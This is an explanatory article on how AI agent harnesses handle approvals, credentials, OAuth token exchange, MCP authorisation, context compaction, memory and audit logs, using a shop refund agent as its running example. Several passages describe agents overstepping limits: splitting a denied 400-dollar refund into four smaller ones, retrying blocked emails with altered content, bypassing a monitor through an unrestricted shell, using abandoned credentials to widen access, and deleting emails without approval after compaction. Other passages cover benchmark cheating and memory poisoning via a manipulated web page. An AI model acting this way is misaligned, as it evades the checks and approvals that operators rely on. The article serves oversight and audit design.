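The text a person approves can differ from the action the harness executes. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers read a dangerous command while the actual action was harmless. A faulty or compromised harness could do the reverse, displaying a refund of 40 dollars and sending one of 400. To rule this out, an investigator needs a record that ties the approval to both the text on the screen and the arguments that the harness executed.

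### Recording refused requests

A payment system can log only the instructions it receives, so it has no entry for a refund that the harness denies. A check before execution handles requests whether or not they go on to run, so it can record both allowed and denied calls. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorisation service, adds a row to its audit log for every decision about a tool. AEGIS also stores the arguments of the calls it blocks.

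*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, then tries again with altered content and gets a person's approval. An auditor who has only the sent email can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them. Similarly, suppose the shop's agent requests a refund of 400 dollars, the harness denies it, and the agent then makes four refunds of 100 dollars. The payment system would show four ordinary refunds, and only the harness's record of the denial would show that the agent had first tried to refund the full amount.

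How an operator restricts a tool also affects what the harness can record. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's list. The model will then rarely try to call the tool, so the log will contain little sign of what the model might have done with it. A narrower rule, such as one against commands that begin with "rm", leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls, which the harness can log.

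A check can't record calls that bypass it. Yuan and colleagues say that AEGIS offers no protection against tool calls made outside the software it monitors. If the shop's agent also had an unrestricted shell, it could run a script that contacts the payment system directly. The check would then record the shell command but no refund request.

### What the checks cost

*Auditable Agents* reports that checking calls before execution and keeping tamper-evident records adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A record is tamper-evident if a reviewer can detect later changes to it. The figure comes from the earlier AEGIS paper, which shares two authors with *Auditable Agents*, so the later paper does not independently confirm it.

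Yuan and colleagues sent 1,000 consecutive tool calls through AEGIS on a local deployment. They timed each call's extraction, round trip to the checking server, classification and policy evaluation. These steps took no more than 8.3 milliseconds for half the calls, 14.7 for 95 percent and 23.1 for 99 percent. The labels in the paper's chart differ slightly, at 8.1, 16.1 and 20.8 milliseconds. Both sets of figures are small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that the paper gives for a typical model call.

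The timed steps don't include signing the record or writing it to the log, although *Auditable Agents* describes the figure as covering mediation with tamper-evident records. Other measurements suggest that signing and logging would add little time. Shah and Kathrotia measured a median of 22.1 microseconds for a wrapper that checks an action and produces a record linked to the previous one. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports about 174 microseconds for all the checks on a request with one tool call, most of it spent verifying signatures. Neither figure can simply be added to the AEGIS result, because both come from software other than AEGIS and the ATI test ran on a single laptop.

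The local test also leaves out the delay in reaching a distant server and the effect of many agents sending calls at once. Human review takes far longer than any of these steps. While a call awaits approval, AEGIS checks for the reviewer's answer every two seconds, which is about 240 times the median overhead, and stops waiting after five minutes.

Checks can also flag harmless calls and miss harmful ones. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a set that its developers had assembled, but wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries that resembled a known attack. The scan looks for 22 patterns, such as suspicious database commands and paths to password files. A $40 refund on the wrong order matches none of them, so AEGIS would allow it unless the shop had written a policy that compares the order number with the customer's orders.

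## Whose credentials the agent acts with

Once the harness has let the refund call through, its code sends an instruction to the payment service. That service is a separate system, often another company's, and it never receives the prompt or the model's output. It receives a web request with an order number, an amount and a credential, which is a key, token or password by which a system recognises who is making a request:

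```http
POST /refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs...
Content-Type: application/json

{"order_id": "1042", "amount": 40}
```

The string after "Bearer" is an access token, and a bearer token works for whoever presents it. The payment service checks that the token is genuine and current, looks up the identity tied to it and logs that identity. It would do the same if an employee's browser, a nightly script or a thief had sent the request. The model that requested the refund plays no part in this check, so calling the refund authenticated means only that the request came with a valid credential.

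### Authentication, authorisation and intent

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation establishes what that caller may do. A payment service can recognise the shop's agent and still refuse the refund because the agent has permission only to read payments. Authentication and authorisation failures can leave different traces. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the MCP standard that covers access to servers, specifies status code 401 for a missing or invalid token and 403 for a valid token with too few permissions.

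Neither check shows that the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, wanted this particular refund. If an injected instruction leads the agent to refund order 1043 instead of 1042, the request still passes both checks because the token is valid and permits refunds. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov, an identity verification company, raised this problem at an industry conference in 2026. An agent may prove that it has a valid passkey, a type of sign-in credential, without anyone having verified what it intends to do. iProov has an interest in selling a solution, but the refund example shows the same gap. Evidence of what the principal wanted has to come from elsewhere, such as the user's message or an approval that includes the order number and the amount.

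### The same refund under four arrangements

The customer on order 1042 has no rights in the payment service, so the refund needs someone else's authority. Suppose Ana, who works in the shop's support team, reads the customer's message and tells the agent to refund 40 dollars. The shop could give the agent access to the payment service in four ways, and each leaves a different log line.

| Credential | The payment service's log line |
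|---|---|
| Ana's own token | `subject=ana@shop.example refund=40.00 order=1042 id=R-5518` |
| Shared service account | `subject=support-service refund=40.00 order=1042 id=R-5518` |
| The agent's own identity | `subject=refund-agent-07 refund=40.00 order=1042 id=R-5518` |
| Delegation | `subject=ana@shop.example actor=refund-agent-07 refund=40.00 order=1042 id=R-5518` |

If the agent uses Ana's own token, the log line matches the one she would leave by issuing the refund herself. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this impersonation, because the receiving system can't distinguish the acting party from the user. If Ana later denies having made the refund, the payment log can't show whether she did. The agent may also gain every right she has, although a token can carry fewer rights than its owner. Some tokens include a client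 identifier, which names the application that requested them. The identifier would show that the refund came through the support application, but if Ana can also issue refunds by hand there, it wouldn't show whether she or the agent issued this one.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The shop could put one key in the harness's configuration and use it for every agent and every employee. An investigator would then have to match R-5518 to a transcript in the shop's own records to find out who asked for the refund. The shop also couldn't revoke the key for one misbehaving agent without cutting off all the others.

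According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), many workloads (separate training and evaluation jobs) in OpenAI's research environment shared, by design, one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. After that service was compromised, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July 2026.

The shared credential probably made attribution harder, because a package service that logs only the credential's identity can't distinguish one workload from another. The report lists poor attribution of a model's network actions among the risks that OpenAI wanted its controls to address. But it traces many actions to individual agents, so other records must have helped, and it doesn't claim that the shared credential stopped investigators from identifying an agent.

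Giving each agent its own identity removes that ambiguity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names two existing standards that could help. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM automates creating, updating and removing identities across systems.

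The shop would still have to decide what "refund-agent-07" stands for. If it stands for a whole deployment of the harness, thousands of refunds will be logged under the same name. If each run gets a new identity, the shop needs a register that links every identity to its transcript. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. Either way, the log line doesn't name Ana, so it would look the same if a different employee had given the instruction or if the agent had started the refund unprompted.

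### How token exchange puts both names in the log

With delegation, the agent acts under its own name, and the token records that it does so for Ana. RFC 8693 provides a way to do this within OAuth, a family of standards for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. In OAuth, an authorisation server issues the tokens, and the service that holds the data or makes the payment accepts them.

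For the refund, the exchange could go as follows:

1. Ana signs in, and the shop's authorisation server issues a token with her as its subject. This token can also contain a "may_act" claim, a statement that refund-agent-07 may act for her.
2. The harness obtains a token with refund-agent-07 as its subject.
3. The harness sends both tokens to the authorisation server. It submits Ana's as the subject token and its own as the actor token, and requests permission to create refunds at the payment service.
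4. The authorisation server validates both tokens and checks whether the agent may act for Ana.
5. The authorisation server issues a new token that identifies both of them.
6. The harness sends the refund instruction with the new token.

The decoded contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "sub": "ana@shop.example",
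  "act": {"sub": "refund-agent-07"},
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "exp": 1791374460
}
```

The "sub" claim identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent. The "aud" claim, short for audience, identifies the service that should accept the token. The last two values are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. This token lasts one minute, as in one of the standard's examples. The payment service verifies the authorisation server's signature and can then log both names, if its engineers have written code to record "act" as well as "sub".

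An operator can use RFC 8693 and still have a log that doesn't identify the agent. The actor token is optional, and without it the exchange can produce only an impersonation token, which has Ana as its subject and no "act" claim. Even when the harness sends both tokens, the authorisation server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both parties. An investigator therefore needs the token's contents, or a log line derived from them, to know which kind of token the agent used.

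If the authorisation server doesn't require the harness to authenticate during the exchange, anyone who steals Ana's token can exchange it for tokens that work elsewhere. Jones and colleagues note that authenticating the caller also lets the server check which parties may impersonate a user or receive delegated rights.

### Scope, lifetime and revocation

A scope is a permission written into a token. The scope "refunds:create" lets the agent issue refunds, but it doesn't restrict them to a particular order or a maximum amount. Each service defines its own scopes, so the payment service could offer a narrower one. If it doesn't, the 40-dollar limit has to come from the harness or the payment service's own rules.

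MCP lets an agent start with few permissions and request more when it needs them. Suppose the shop's agent begins with "orders:read" and then calls the refund tool. The server should refuse with a 403 response that names the missing scope, and the harness can then request a new token. Under the standard, that request should include the old scopes as well as the new one, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. Because the agent's permissions can grow during a session, an investigator has to know which token it held at the time of the refund.

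The server can base the required scope on a call's arguments, for example by requiring a separate permission for refunds above 100 dollars. But if a server doesn't specify a scope at first contact, under MCP the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the permissions needed for basic functions, so if the server lists everything it offers, the client will request more than those functions need. Frequent requests for consent can also wear users out, as Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, warned at the same 2026 conference.

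Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, which limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. Many programs also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. An agent whose access tokens last one minute may therefore keep its access for weeks. According to Jones and colleagues, a token exchange typically doesn't produce a refresh token, but it can when the agent has to work after the user has left.

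Revocation cancels a credential before it expires. Token exchange complicates this because it creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Suppose the agent obtains a one-hour token on Ana's authority at 11:59, and she leaves the company at noon. Cancelling her original token doesn't by itself cancel the agent's, so the agent could keep issuing refunds in her name until 12:59. RFC 8693 allows systems to pass revocations on but doesn't require it, so the shop would have to build that link itself or use tokens that expire sooner.

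All of this depends on the authorisation server keeping its token-signing key secret. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), the guidelines cite a case in which foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and read government email. The attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Someone who stole the shop's signing key could likewise create a token with Ana as its subject and any agent as its actor. The payment service would accept the token and write a false line to its log.

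The guidelines make cloud providers responsible for protecting signing keys and issuing tokens securely, and make their customers responsible for access policies and reviewing permissions. An investigation into a forged token may therefore need records from both.

### Keeping the secret out of the context

The model can request a refund without having the credential, because the harness adds the token when it sends the instruction. If the shop put the token in the prompt instead, the model provider would receive it and the transcript would contain a copy. An injected instruction could then lead the model to include the token in an email or a web request.

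Harness code can leak a token as well. Model Context Protocol requires clients to send tokens in a header and forbids putting them in the query part of a web address, which servers often log. It also warns that attackers who obtain stored or logged tokens can make requests that appear legitimate. An audit log that stores full request headers would expose working credentials to everyone who can read it.

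MCP servers that run on the user's own computer usually get their credentials from the environment, a set of values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. If the agent's shell tool starts with the same values, a single command can print them. The credentials then become part of a tool result, which the harness sends to the model. The operator can prevent this by starting the shell without those values, or by running the server in a separate sandbox.

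*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a NIST blog post from August, warns about long-lived keys left as plain text in configuration files and logs, and about agents that find abandoned credentials and use them to widen their own access. @IT gives a detailed account of the NIST post in Japanese in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. One of the remedies the NIST post mentions is DPoP, an OAuth extension that ties a token to a cryptographic key the caller holds. A thief who copies such a token can't use it without the key. But DPoP gives no protection if the thief controls the harness, because the harness can use both the token and the key.

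### What the Model Context Protocol requires

MCP's authorisation rules are optional, so a payment company that offers its refund tool through an MCP server doesn't have to use them. If the company does use them, the harness first contacts the server without a token and receives a 401 response that helps it find the authorisation server. The harness then opens a browser window where Ana signs in and consents. After that, it obtains an access token and attaches it to every request it makes to the MCP server.

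The harness has to specify the MCP server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other service. The server also must not forward the token to another system. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) explains that forwarding can damage the audit trail, because the server may be unable to tell its clients apart and the next system's logs may attribute requests to the wrong source.

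Suppose the MCP server has to call the payment company's internal refund system. MCP's rules require a separate token for that call. If the server uses a token of its own, the refund system's log will show the MCP server and may not mention Ana or the shop's agent. Token exchange could preserve both names, and RFC 8693 includes an example in which a service exchanges the token it received for one that a backend system accepts. But MCP doesn't list RFC 8693 among the standards it builds on, so an investigator can't assume that a server following MCP passes on the user's identity.

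Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that authorisation under the protocol's July revision may involve several systems, services and organisations. Each may keep its own log and use its own name for the caller.

### Whether agents need new identity standards

Many specialists think existing standards are enough if operators apply them properly. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST project on that basis to show how companies could use OAuth, SPIFFE and similar standards with agents. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses. He said at the conference that more respondents favored evolutionary standards than revolutionary ones.

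The case for evolving existing identity practices is that many of the failures are old. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes a warning from Fisher's post that shared credentials, static tokens and overly broad access would bring back weaknesses that specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. OpenAI's shared package credential fits this description. Giving each workload its own credential is an established practice that needs no new theory of agent identity.

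The case for new standards is stronger when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the shop's support agent hands the refund to a second agent that specialises in payments. RFC 8693 can record this by placing one "act" claim inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent-02",
    "act": {"sub": "refund-agent-07"}
  }
}
```

The outer claim identifies the current agent, and the inner claim identifies the agent that acted before it. RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only, so the payment service must not use them in access decisions, such as rejecting a refund because it began with an untrusted agent. The standard also doesn't define how services should preserve and verify the chain over several exchanges. If the payments agent omits its actor token at one step, its name may never enter the record.

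McGuinness (2026) proposes a partial remedy in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in April. McGuinness argues that the building blocks exist but that different kinds of token represent the acting party inconsistently. The draft defines a common form of the "act" claim, with a field for the type of actor, and a way for servers to announce that they support it. Each operator still decides which agents may act for which users. The draft is one person's proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. Unfinished drafts are common in this field, however, and MCP's authorisation rules rest on a draft of OAuth 2.1.

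NIST's position is compatible with both arguments. In October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide to help address this.

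For one agent working for one shop, the argument for extending existing standards is stronger, because token exchange already records both Ana and the agent in the same log line. Chains that cross company boundaries also need at least an agreed format and a way to verify each step. OAuth extensions may supply both, so the need for better standards doesn't by itself justify replacing the existing ones.

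Even a verified chain would not fully settle who was responsible. Nian and colleagues point out that recent work on delegation addresses who may act, but that tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved. If the support agent gave the payments agent the wrong order number, every token in the chain could still be valid. To find the mistake, an investigator would have to compare what one agent sent with what the other received.

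## How repeated cycles add up to behaviour

Suppose the shop asks its agent to work through 25 refund requests, starting with order 1042. The agent looks up each order and then issues the refund, so the job takes 50 cycles. The model keeps nothing between cycles, but each prompt contains all the earlier calls and results, so the agent continues with the next order instead of returning to order 1042. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the old one and adds the latest call and result at the end.

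OpenAI can also store the conversation, so a harness sends only the new part. Codex doesn't use this option, partly to support customers who don't allow OpenAI to retain their data.

### Plans, corrections and persistence

In the refund job, the model's twentieth request depends on the nineteen earlier requests and their results. Much of what people call the agent's behaviour exists only in that sequence.

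An agent's plan is a piece of text. Codex, for example, offers the model a tool called update_plan for keeping a task plan, but the model doesn't have to follow the plan it records there. To find out whether the agent followed its plan, a reader has to compare the plan with the later tool calls. A correction also takes at least two calls. If the model looks up order 1024, gets back "no such order" and then looks up 1042, each call alone is an ordinary look-up, and a reader can recognise the correction only by reading them together.

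An agent's persistence is a long run of responses that each contain a tool call, since a response without one ends the turn. The harness may cause some of this persistence. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to ten hours to replicate research papers. Whenever the model produced a message without a tool call, the harness sent it a message saying that it should take the next step and had plenty of time left. An agent that keeps working after it has written "finished" may be responding to such a message.

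### What a growing context costs

Let b be the number of tokens in the starting prompt and k the number that each cycle adds. The first request sends b tokens, the second b + k and the third b + 2k. Over n cycles, the harness sends

nb + kn(n − 1)/2

input tokens in total. If the refund job starts with 10,000 tokens and each cycle adds 2,000, then 50 cycles send 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million tokens, though the last request holds only 108,000. Twice as many cycles would send 10.9 million, or 3.7 times as many tokens.

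Prompt caching cuts most of this cost. As a model processes a prompt, it computes values for each token, called key-value states, that it uses to process later tokens. The provider can save these states and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. For models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to save a token's states for at least 30 minutes. Reading them back costs a tenth of the ordinary price on most of these models and a twentieth on a few. The last column below assumes the one-tenth price and a cache that works every time.

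| Cycles | Tokens in the last request | Input tokens sent in total | Cost with caching, in ordinary-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | 51,200 |
| 25 | 58,000 | 850,000 | 151,700 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 2,950,000 | 419,200 |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10,900,000 | 1,329,200 |

For 50 cycles, caching reduces the input cost to about a seventh. The saving may be smaller in practice because the saved states are kept on individual machines, and a request that reaches a different machine can't use them. The states may also expire while the agent waits, for example if an employee takes an hour to approve a refund.

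The provider can reuse saved states only up to the first token that differs. A harness that puts the current time at the top of the prompt makes the model process everything after it again on each call. A bug in Codex once caused the same waste by listing MCP tools in an inconsistent order. Engineers therefore have a financial reason to add new text at the end and leave earlier text alone, which is why Codex announces a changed sandbox setting in a new message. The same pricing discourages clean-up, because if the harness deletes an injected instruction from an early look-up result, the shop pays to process the rest of the conversation again.

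Caching should affect cost and speed but not what the model does. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on seven families of open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in which it did change the models' behaviour. The harness had removed an abandoned line of work from the request, but the server kept the old key-value states, which changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open, rather than in caches that match exact text.

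### How errors add up

An agent that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time has about a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without an error, assuming errors are independent and nobody repairs them. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent per step.

The agent can often use returned results to repair an error, such as a wrong order number. If 1 percent of steps contain an error and the agent repairs four out of five of them, only 0.2 percent of steps leave a lasting fault, and about 90 percent of 50-step runs end without one.

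But the loop can also carry an error forward, because a mistake stays in the context for every later call. If the agent misreads the shop's 30-day return limit as 90 days on the first order, it may then approve every late request in the queue. This one misreading could lead to twenty wrong refunds, whereas an independent 1 percent chance of error at each step would produce an average of only half a wrong step in a 50-step run.

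Mistakes that don't trigger an error message are especially hard to repair. Shah and Kathrotia cite ToolMaze, a test in which agents recovered worst when tools returned plausible but corrupted data, because the agents trusted it. Another study they cite found that agents that retried blindly repeated the same underlying errors. The 61 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast for a particular agent, and an operator has to measure complete runs to forecast it better.

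### How compaction replaces the context

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. GPT-5.3-Codex has a window of 400,000 tokens, which the refund agent would fill after about 195 cycles. Salle and colleagues report that harnesses usually compact the context when it reaches 90 to 95 percent of the window. Keeping the context small also helps because response quality declines as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

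The harness can start by shortening individual items in the conversation. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes cutting long tool outputs short, removing repeated file copies and keeping recent events in more detail than old ones. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes clearing old tool results that the agent no longer needs. If that isn't enough, a model can write a summary to replace the older part of the conversation. Anthropic's service does this on its own servers, and the developer can keep the latest turns word for word or supply different summary instructions.

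OpenAI's service replaces older content with an encrypted item instead of a readable summary. According to OpenAI, automatic compaction works as follows:

1. The developer sets a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens.
2. When the context crosses the threshold, OpenAI's server compacts it.
3. The server adds an encrypted compaction item to the response and removes older content from the context before the model continues.
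4. The harness adds the compaction item to its copy of the conversation and can drop everything before it.
5. The next request contains the compaction item and whatever came after it, and the model continues from there.

OpenAI describes the item as carrying "key prior state and reasoning" and as "not intended to be human-interpretable". A harness can also request compaction through a separate service, which returns a complete new context for the harness to pass on unchanged. Some of that context may be readable, since OpenAI's sample response shows the user's message in plain text before the encrypted item. An older version of the documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, said that all user messages would be kept word for word. The current guide says only that the new context can include items from the old one.

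After compaction, the agent's actions depend partly on content that the operator can't read. Suppose a customer first asked for 60 dollars and the agent found from the order that the correct amount was 40. If the server then compacts the context and the model requests 60, the operator can't check whether the compaction item left out the correction or the model failed to use it. An operator who saved the earlier messages can see what was compacted but still can't read the resulting item.

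If the developer added a tool during the conversation, automatic compaction also stores the tool's definition in the compaction item. The model can then call a tool that doesn't appear in the readable part of the request.

In early versions of Codex, the user had to start compaction with a command, and it produced a plain-text summary. Codex now uses OpenAI's compaction service automatically, which Bolin says is more efficient. A developer who needs to read the agent's state can still write a separate summariser, but then has to check what it leaves out.

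### Rules that disappear in compaction

Salle and colleagues tested how repeated compaction affects long tasks. They ran four models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that it could run but not read. The first message set three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no program derived from the original or wrapped around it. At each compaction, the model wrote a summary that replaced the whole conversation, including that message.

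On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, the tenth about two and the fifteenth 2.4, although the instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary built on the previous one, so once a rule was omitted, later summaries could not recover it. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7.

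The loss was barely visible in the scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, the compaction threshold made no measurable difference to performance. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on the paper-replication task, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The experiment doesn't show that losing a rule led agents to break it, because the cheating the researchers found had begun before the first compaction.

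*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, unauthorised deletions fell to 13 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore caused a large share of the deletions, but probably not all of them. In the session shown in the paper, the summary also described the task as deleting emails rather than suggesting deletions. The experiment used only one model, gpt-oss-120b.

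Estimates of how often compaction drops instructions vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, many of them stitched together from unrelated conversations, and found that summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17 percent of the instructions on average. They tested mostly open-weight models. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81 percent of instructions survived the next compaction. The 81 percent is probably closer to what users of commercial coding agents experience, but it relies on a language model's judgment of which instructions survived, and the figure was 75.5 percent when a second model judged them.

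In those real sessions, summaries dropped 6 percent of requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover the requirements about what to build from files it has already written, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, found a similar difference between kinds of task. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, had a model summarise the context to about a tenth of its length partway through, and let the agent continue. The agent then solved 56.7 percent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 percent with the best of the twelve summarising models. Later cuts made the agent do worse on web research, because its findings were mostly in the context, but it did better on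 coding after a late cut because much of its work was already in files.

When a summary left out progress, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of permitted actions, and it was more likely to stop early when a summary stated a guess as fact. Compaction may not explain the whole drop from 100 percent, because the researchers kept only tasks with three successes in a row, and a fourth run might have failed even without compaction.

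After compaction, the shop's agent can still look up refunds already paid in the payment system. An instruction that an employee typed halfway through the job, such as "don't refund anything from the March sale", is easier to lose. OpenCode puts the standing instructions back next to each new summary, so a rule included in them would survive. Wang and colleagues used a separate step to copy a user's constraints out of the conversation and attach them to the summary, which kept over 90 percent of them. Compaction doesn't affect a rule that the harness enforces.

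### Memory files

Some harnesses let an agent write notes to a file and load them into later conversations. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory, whichever comes first. Memory can also preserve information through compaction, when a summary replaces the agent's context. A testing toolkit from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, can warn the model to save important content before this happens.

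A memory file lets one conversation affect a later one. If a customer tells the agent in March that the manager has approved refunds without a receipt, the agent may save "refunds without receipt approved". In May the harness loads that note into a conversation with a different customer, and the model may treat it as shop policy. The May transcript can contain the note without showing that it came from a customer's unverified claim.

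Shah and Kathrotia call this failure authority collapse, in which the memory keeps a claim but loses the limits that came with its source. In a study they cite, it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Attackers can also exploit memory. In another study they cite, a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and later recalled them on other websites.

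### Sub-agents

An agent can also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which runs its own loop with a separate context. In the refund job, the main agent could give each order to a new sub-agent and receive a short answer, such as "order 1042: 40 dollars refunded". At the token counts used above, a sub-agent that looks up an order, refunds it and reports back sends 36,000 input tokens over three calls. The 25 sub-agents would send 900,000 in total, plus whatever the main agent sends, while one agent doing everything would send 2.95 million.

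Harnesses differ in how they limit sub-agents. Raschka describes read-only sub-agents that can create only a limited number of further levels of sub-agents. A read-only sub-agent could look up order 1042 but would have to leave the refund to the main agent. In Codex, sub-agents usually inherit much of the main agent's sandbox and approval settings, so they may be able to act as well as read.

A sub-agent receives only the context that the harness or main agent passes on. If a customer wrote "refund it only if it hasn't shipped" and the main agent passes on only "refund order 1042", the sub-agent can't follow the condition. The main transcript would then show the customer's condition and a report of a completed refund, while the look-up showing that the parcel had already shipped would be in the sub-agent's transcript.

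## What each cycle leaves on record

Even without sub-agents, the records of the refund on order 1042 are split among the harness, the model provider and the payment service, each of which writes its own in a different format and for different readers.

### Transcripts, traces and audit trails

A transcript is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results in one agent run. The harness builds the next prompt from it, and a user may scroll back through it. It often omits details that neither purpose requires, such as the harness version or the rule that allowed a refund.

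A debugging trace helps engineers find out why a run failed or took too long. It contains a timed entry for each operation. Engineers often keep traces from only a sample of runs, because a sample is enough to find a slow database.

An audit trail is for people who weren't involved and may not trust those who were, such as auditors or regulators. It has to cover every refund, since a sample might leave out the disputed one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines it as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people responsible and to their approvals and waivers (decisions to set aside a normal control).

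One file can serve all three purposes if it has enough detail. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data. An engineer could count calls from that log, but an auditor couldn't tell whose data the agent had read.

### Who records the refund

Suppose a payment company offers the refund tool through an MCP server. Five systems may then hold a record of the refund.

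| Where | What the record can contain | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The full prompt, the model's output and the exact model version | Whether the harness ran the tool call |
| Harness | The request it sent, the tool call, the policy decision, any approval and the result | The provider's additions to the prompt, and events inside the tool |
| Tool server | The tool name, the arguments and its own request to the payment service | The customer's message and the order look-up |
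| Payment service | The order number, amount, credential and refund number | The prompt, and any refund the harness refused |
| Network | The time, the addresses and the amount of data | The content, if encrypted, and the tool call behind the connection |

The payment service has the best evidence that money moved, and the harness has the best evidence of which rule allowed the payment. Network records contain the least detail, but they don't depend on the harness. If a firewall logged a connection to the payment service when the harness logged no tool call, another program on the same machine may have made the connection. The provider may have no record, because some customers don't let it retain their data.

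Some companies also send model calls through a gateway, a server that applies company-wide rules and passes requests on. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) says a gateway can record which model answered, how long it took and how many tokens it used, but not tools that run inside the harness or calls that bypass the gateway. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, so this admission of its limits is fairly credible.

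### A complete record of one tool call

A full entry for the refund, written by the harness, might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T12:00:03Z",
  "run_id": "run-8c21",
  "parent_run_id": null,
  "response_id": "resp_52d0",
  "call_id": "call_7f3a",
  "user": "ana@shop.example",
  "agent": "refund-agent-07",
  "model_requested": "model-x",
  "model_served": "model-x-2026-09-15",
  "harness_version": "4.2.1",
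  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "1042", "amount": 40},
  "policy": {"decision": "allow", "rule": "refund-limit-100", "version": 3},
  "approver": null,
  "result": {"status": "processed", "refund_id": "R-5518"},
  "context_hash": "sha256:6b1f..."
}
```

The time comes from the harness's clock, which may differ by a few seconds from the payment service's. The run identifier covers everything from the user's message to the final reply. Within the run, the response identifier marks one model call, and the call identifier marks one tool call. The user and agent names come from the delegation token.

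The entry names both the model requested and the model that answered because a provider can direct a general name to different versions over time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes the same distinction, giving "gpt-4" as an example of the first and "gpt-4-0613" as an example of the second. The harness version matters because the harness's code determines the tool descriptions and checks. If an update changed the unit of the refund amount from dollars to cents, the same arguments would produce a different refund.

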